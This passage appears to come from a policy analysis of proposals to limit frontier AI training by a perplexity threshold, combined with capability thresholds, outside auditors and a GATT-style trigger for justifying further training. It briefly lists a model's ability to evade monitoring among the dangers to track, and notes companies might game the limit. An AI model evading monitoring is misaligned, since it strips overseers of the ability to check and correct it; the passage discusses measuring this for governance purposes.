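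A perplexity limit could still be useful. Ivanov estimated in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that, when perplexity stayed the same, reasoning models with downloadable weights improved 52 per cent as fast as the best such models did overall (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent). If leading companies' models behaved similarly, a limit could slow progress by up to about half. Ivanov warns that they might not, especially if the limit pushed companies to put more effort into other kinds of training.

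Larsen and colleagues would still support a limit run by "a reasonable third party". They consider perplexity harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force, then advance very quickly once someone relaxed or broke it.

Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to the dangers than perplexity is, but harder to measure, as the uncertainty over Anthropic's research threshold showed. Faisal reports that Kaplan would have outside auditors work within the companies to verify the measurements. This would help because outsiders cannot test unreleased models on their own.

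The two proposals could work together. The rule could require a developer to stop and justify going further if its model reached either a low loss or a high capability score, just as any one of the GATT's listed circumstances is enough for the security exception. Auditors would check the measurements, and the developer would make the first judgment about its safeguards. The auditors would still have to interpret the rule. Larsen and colleagues point out that if a company starts training its models to predict several tokens at once, it may be unclear whether the company is gaming the limit or has just changed its method.
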